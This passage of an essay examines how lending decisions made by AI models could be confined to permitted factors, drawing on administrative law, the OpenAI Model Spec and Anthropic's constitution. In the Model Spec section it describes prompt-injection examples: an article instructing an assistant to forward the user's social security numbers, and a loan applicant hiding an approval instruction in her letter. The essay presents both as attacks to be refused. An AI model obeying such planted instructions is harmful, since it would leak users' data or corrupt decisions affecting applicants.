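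An atomist could answer that the real reason was "she missed two payments that she was able to make", not just "she missed two payments", and that the longer description counts against an applicant every time. Dancy would reply that further facts can disable the longer description too. For someone writing a list, this dispute matters less than it seems, because on either view the lender needs a fact that the payment record doesn't contain.

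Holism also doesn't prove that lists must fail. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two philosophers who defend moral principles, point out that a principle can include its own exceptions. "Missed payments count against an applicant unless she was in hospital" is consistent with holism, and it fits on a list. Interactions among the permitted factors aren't a problem either, because the function g can combine the factors in any way. Holism is a bigger problem for the extra requirement that an improvement in any factor must never hurt the applicant.

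The critic therefore needs a further premise, that the exceptions are too varied to foresee. This is partly an empirical question, and a lender could estimate the answer for its own applicants. Suppose it reads 2,000 explanations for missed payments and sorts them into kinds, and 30 of those kinds turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to work out how much they have yet to see, puts the chance that the next explanation is of a new kind at about

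30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

The estimate assumes that future applicants resemble past ones, so a pandemic would make it unreliable. A lender that sorts explanations more finely will also find more kinds. But the estimate suggests how the objection could be weak for consumer loans and much stronger for, say, parole decisions, where the files are longer and the circumstances more varied.

### Something new to say

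English administrative law has its own version of the objection, the rule against fettering a discretion. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1971). A 1966 Act let the government make grants towards new industrial plant, and officials had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen wanted a grant for the cylinders in which it sold gas. It had spent more than £4 million on them, but each cost about £20.

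Lord Reid held that a department with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided it is always willing to listen to anyone "with something new to say". The company lost because the officials had listened to its arguments and kept to their policy. Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result, but he doubted the point of making officials consider applications that their policy would certainly defeat. He thought an applicant could argue for a change of policy instead.

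The rule entitles people to a hearing, which is less than the critic of lists wants, but a council could easily break it by using a model. If the model receives only three facts and the staff never depart from its answer, nobody at the council has listened to the woman with the hospital letter. Giving the model her letter is not enough either. If the council added a hospital explanation to a thousand files and no decision changed, it would struggle to show that its staff or the model had taken such explanations into account.

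The fettering rule binds officials who have discretion under a statute. When the legislature lists the only factors they may use, as Congress did for health premiums, officials have no discretion to fetter. The rule doesn't bind private lenders, though they face the same practical problem. There are at least three ways to let the decision-maker consider the hospital stay without letting it consider everything else, and each has a drawback.

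### Listing purposes

A rule could state what the lender must find out, such as whether the applicant is able and willing to repay this loan, and allow any fact that bears on it. The hospital stay would then count, because payments she missed while seriously ill are poor evidence of what she will do when well. Courts already read broad statutory powers in roughly this way.

This would also allow phone type back in, because a lender could cite the German furniture shop as evidence that it bears on willingness to repay. A regulator that wanted to exclude it would have to require an explanation beyond correlation, and people will disagree about which explanations are good enough, as the judges did about married teachers in Poole. Purposes can also conflict. If a council's loan scheme exists both to help people in urgent need and to get the money back, a recent illness may strengthen an application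 on need and weaken it on repayment.

Checking compliance also becomes much harder. Without a fixed r(x), the auditor must again test suspicious factors one at a time, then argue about whether each one that affects decisions serves the purpose.

A narrower version avoids some of this. The rule-maker keeps the list of three factors but states what each is evidence of, such as "repayment history, as evidence of willingness to pay". An unlisted fact may then count only if it changes what a listed fact shows about this applicant. The hospital stay counts because it explains two missed payments, but the phone doesn't because it explains nothing in her record. Some lender will probably argue that a missed payment means more when it comes from an Android user, but that claim would be hard to defend in terms of willingness to pay.

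### Exceptions with reasons attached

A rule can also make the three factors the default and let an unlisted factor count only after someone has named it, justified it and had it reviewed. For example, the model that decides can see only the form, while a separate model reads the letter and may propose an exception. The proposal must identify the unlisted fact, the evidence for it, the entry on the form that it affects and why it matters. If a reviewer accepts the proposal, the lender corrects the entry and runs the decision again.

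Because of this separation, an undeclared factor can get from the letter to the final decision only through the exception process. A rule that merely required a model to declare any unlisted factor would depend on disclosures that models often fail to make.

Philosophers and computer scientists have formal tools for recording exceptions of this type. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest combining such tools with machine learning. One of them, abstract argumentation, treats a case as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls. For the applicant in hospital, the arguments might be:

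- A: she missed two payments, so she may not repay.
- B: she was in hospital, so the missed payments reveal little. This attacks A.
- C: the bank's records date both missed payments before her admission. This attacks B.

With only A and B on the record, B defeats A, so the missed payments don't count. If the lender then discovers C, it defeats B, and A stands again. The computer only keeps track of which arguments survive. A person still has to decide whether one argument defeats another.

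The main weakness is that the model proposing exceptions has read the entire letter. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same hospital explanation, half of them write formally and half casually, and the model raises the explanation for 90% of the formal writers and 70% of the casual ones. If the reviewer accepts every proposal, 450 formal writers and 350 casual writers have their records corrected. Tone has affected the outcome even though no reviewer saw it listed as a reason. An auditor can test for this with counterfactual pairs, but again she has to think of tone first. Applicants who don't realise that the hospital stay could help them will also do worse, so it is better to ask everyone on the form whether something outside their control caused a missed payment.

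The lender could also use exceptions against applicants, and a lender that wanted to use phone type might propose it as an exception for every Android user. A rule-maker can prevent this by allowing exceptions only in the applicant's favour, but then the lender must ignore some good warnings. If an applicant writes that she is about to quit her job to travel, the lender would still have to rely on last year's income, as shown on the form. A rule-maker could reasonably allow unfavourable exceptions that correct a listed fact in this way, if the lender notifies the applicant before the decision.

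Once reviewers have accepted the same exception many times, the rule-maker can add it to the form so that later applicants won't need a review. The list would then grow from decided cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's own guidance to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case, so real systems of government also need clarifications and rulings. Such a list is still closed at any given moment, which keeps it testable, but the first person with each new kind of problem has to wait for a review.

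### Sending the case to a person

The lender could instead pass any unusual case to an employee. The European Union's data protection regulation allows a firm to make an important decision about someone entirely by computer because of a contract or with her consent, but it gives her the right to have a person intervene and to express her point of view.

The expense of reviews depends on how many people request them. If a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a quarter of them request a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. A large lender can afford that. For a small lender that advertises an answer within a minute, the delay may be a bigger problem than the wages.

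Human reviewers also bring back problems that the list was supposed to remove. A reviewer who opens the full file will see the donation to the mosque and the lower-case typing, and an auditor cannot test her by having her repeat the decision on a thousand altered files. Two reviewers may also treat the same hospital stay differently. The lender can reduce these problems by showing reviewers only the form, the explanation and the evidence for it, and by sending some cases to two reviewers to see how often they agree.

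A reviewer may also start confirming the model's decisions out of habit, so the lender should record how often reviewers change the result. If they changed none of 5,000 refusals, either the model was remarkably good or the reviewers weren't properly considering the applicants' cases, and a public body would have to show which explanation was true.

For loan decisions, the exception process seems better than unrestricted review because it leaves a record of which considerations counted and why. A person should probably still make the final judgement on each new kind of exception, since such cases will be few and each ruling may apply to later applicants.

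### Assistants with no single purpose

The decisions discussed so far each had a purpose that someone could write down, but general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have no single purpose. The same model might help a tobacco company with its business plan, tutor a child in algebra and rank job applicants. Its developer can't infer from a statute what is relevant, and no list of facts could cover all three tasks. The two best-known developers have instead published long documents about how their models should behave.

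OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which OpenAI reorganised the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

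Parts of the Spec list considerations, much as a statute might. Before an assistant takes an action with side effects, such as deleting someone's emails, it should consider whether it can avoid irreversible steps, whether the action is proportionate to the goal, and whether it might unpleasantly surprise the user. It has to balance these against finishing the job quickly and well. OpenAI describes such lists as a way to get consistent choices "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October update let users explicitly override this guidance.

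Other parts exclude considerations. Under an older version, which OpenAI (2025) published in October, text that a user quotes and output from tools such as a web search carry no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article about productivity, and the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and mention the instruction, but not act on it. Mowshowitz found this system of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The older version also bars models from pursuing certain aims of their own, including revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown and enforcing the law. A model may consider these matters only as far as it needs to to carry out its instructions.

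These exclusions concern how a model uses a fact. The assistant may not follow the instruction in the article, but it may treat the instruction's presence as evidence that someone has tampered with the page. Lord Goff drew a similar line in *Venables*, where the minister could consider public concern about a type of crime but not public demands about one offender. If a loan applicant hides a line in her letter telling the lender's model to approve her, the model must not obey it. Whether the lender may hold the attempt against her is a separate question, and under the three-factor list it may not.

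The Spec settles some questions of weight by ranking the sources of instructions: OpenAI's fixed rules, its other system-level rules, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then those of the user. Within a level, much depends on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the current version about the risks of reading instructions too literally or too loosely. A model that sticks to the exact wording will be least useful in situations that nobody foresaw, but one that acts on its own view of a person's true wishes substitutes its judgement for hers. OpenAI says the model should point out overlooked consequences and leave the choice to the person. A lending assistant that followed this advice would tell the loan officer that both missed payments fell within a hospital stay, and ask whether she wanted to count them.

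Anthropic relies more heavily on judgement. It trains Claude on a constitution, which *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) describes as an 84-page document meant to instil good judgement and ethical character, in place of a list of rules and decision procedures. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude’s Constitution* mainly for Claude to read. It still names factors Claude should consider when a request might lead to harm: how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, whether the information is freely available, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else to do so. It assigns no numbers to these factors and leaves Claude to weigh them together.

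A few things are not left for Claude to weigh. It must never help with a short list of catastrophic acts, such as making weapons capable of mass casualties, however good the argument for helping seems. It should treat instructions inside a shared document or email as information about that document, much as OpenAI's models should. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to favour Anthropic's commercial interests when advising people.

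Both documents contain matters that a model should weigh, matters that it must exclude, and a large optional group in between. They therefore resemble the three legal categories far more than a closed list like California's insurance factors. That is sensible for an assistant that may face any request, but it gives an applicant little protection when a lender puts the assistant in charge of loans, because neither document makes her phone irrelevant by default.

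The lender can supply the missing rule as an instruction. Under OpenAI's hierarchy, "consider only income, existing debt and repayment history" has a developer's authority, so a model should follow it unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. But models don't always do what their documents describe. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those models are now old, and OpenAI chose the test prompts to cover the text of the Spec, so the scores don't predict how often a current model would break a lender's rule. To confine the model to the permitted considerations, a lender would still have to control what it reads.

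Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's mainline, general-access models. According to its preface, some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a lender that buys a specialised model can't assume that the published document applies.

### Standards for a role

A document that covers every task has to be vague about each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deal with this by attaching standards to the role an AI system plays. A system that assesses loans should meet the standards for assessing loans, and a general assistant those for a good assistant. The people with a stake in each role should negotiate and agree on its standards.

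They propose this as a replacement for what they call the preferentist approach, in which developers try to make a model satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. One of their objections is that preferences change with time and context, so what someone wanted in one setting is a poor guide to what they want in another. Another is that people may prefer things that no one should help them get. For example, a model that matched a loan officer's preference not to lend to Muslims would be doing its job badly.

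Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that when people rate how well a model's answer follows instructions, they are judging how good it is as an answer of that kind, not whether it would be best for the user overall or for the world. Developers often combine such ratings into a single score and treat it as a measure of what people want. If raters compared two loan assessments, many might choose the friendlier one. With a standard for the role, they would instead judge whether the assessment used the applicant's income, debts and record properly, which is more useful to know.

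Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preference-based training for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, provided the system's effects stay within the task. Lending is narrow in that sense, but lender and applicant would make different trade-offs, so somebody has to decide whose trade-offs the training should reflect.

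Roles help specify which considerations a general-purpose model may rely on, because a role gives the model a purpose that it otherwise lacks. Once a lender uses the model as a loan officer, the list of proper considerations for loans applies, whatever the model does elsewhere. But the existing standards for a role assume that a human fills it. Nobody had to tell loan officers to ignore how fast an applicant scrolled through a website, because no loan officer could have known. Professional norms leave out many rules like this because human limits made them unnecessary, and a developer who copied the written norms into a model would leave them out too.

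The boundaries between roles can also be unclear. An assistant might help a landlord write a letter, then summarise three tenants' applications, then answer "which one would you choose?", moving from secretary to decision-maker in one conversation. Standards for a role would need to define when it begins, and the safest test is probably whether someone is about to rely on the answer to choose between people.

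### Discretion that nobody wrote down

If a document names considerations and leaves their weight to judgement, training still has to give them some weight. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues (2025) examined who sets that weight. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, guided by principles such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. Buyl and colleagues call their latitude in choosing "discretion", an idea borrowed from law.

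It sorts the pairs by what the principles recommend. In some pairs, every principle that applies favours the same answer. In others, the principles conflict or none of them favours either answer, so the rater must use discretion. This gives a simple measure of arbitrary choice, which is how often a rater picks the answer that all the applicable principles oppose. If the principles agree on 50 pairs and a rater goes against them on 10, then 20% of her choices on those 50 pairs were arbitrary by this measure.

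For the pairs where principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues record which principle each rater or model tends to follow, then use this to rank the principles for each one and compare the rankings. In publicly available safety datasets, they found that models trained on people's choices developed their own ways of settling conflicts, which could differ from the people's. They suggest that this undermines the point of having principles.

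That conclusion is a little too strong. The principles still decide the clear cases, and a rater who disagrees on one may have noticed something relevant that no principle covers, as a reviewer would with the hospital stay. The measure can't distinguish a thoughtful exception from a careless mistake. But the research does show that if a developer doesn't specify in the document how much weight each principle gets, the raters and the training procedure will determine it without anyone having approved the result.

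A lender can use the same method on a list of permitted factors by taking pairs of applicants where income favours one and repayment history favours the other, and counting how often each is preferred. If the applicant with the better history is preferred in 85% of the pairs, the lender has learned that its policy usually puts history ahead of income, a ranking it may never have chosen. California's regulator gets similar information from insurers' formulas, and the law there sets the ranking. A lender using a language model would have to measure the ranking first and then decide whether to accept it.

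### Who decides what is relevant?

Developers already have considerable influence. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company may propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also collects public feedback. It argues that if it trained a model to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude.

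Both companies are entitled to say what their products will refuse to do, but they have much less claim to decide what is relevant to a loan. They don't know the lender's customers, and if many lenders rent the same model, one company's opinion about missed payments would affect an applicant at all of them. People outside the companies may also find the documents hard to examine. Yuval Shany, a law professor, criticises Anthropic's constitution on this ground in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic explains in the preface that the text puts precision ahead of accessibility and covers topics that may interest human readers less. Shany replies that people may well want to know the details of something that affects them, and that Anthropic could have written a version for them.

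The organisation that uses the model is better placed to say which facts it needs. It knows the decision, has the past records and will have to defend the result. Williams would have public authorities make these choices themselves. But a private lender profits from any factor that predicts default, so it will tend to consider many factors relevant. It could reasonably propose a list, but someone else should have to approve it.

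A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, can provide that approval. It can bind every lender at once, so no lender loses customers by giving up the phone, and voters can remove the people responsible. But it can be slow, as with California's rules on safety records, and it is far from individual cases, so a legislature drafting a list for loans would probably not think of an applicant whose bank had frozen the wrong account.

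The applicants know about such things from experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore involve everyone with a stake in the standards, and would rather seek agreement than add up preferences. In a simple vote, 60% of borrowers could choose a list that lowers their own interest rates at the expense of the other 40%. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid that but might produce no list at all. Looking for standards that each group could reasonably accept is more promising, though someone still has to decide who takes part, and it is easy to leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

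It seems best to divide the authority according to what each party knows. The legislature can fix the purpose of the decision and the factors that must never count. The lender can propose the permitted factors, with evidence, for a regulator to approve or reject. Applicants can comment on the draft and later ask for exceptions nobody thought of. The developer has the narrower job of supplying a model that can follow the list and warning the lender when a new version handles the same files differently. Without that warning, an update could change how the model reads hospital letters, and the next applicant could not know that the last one got the loan.
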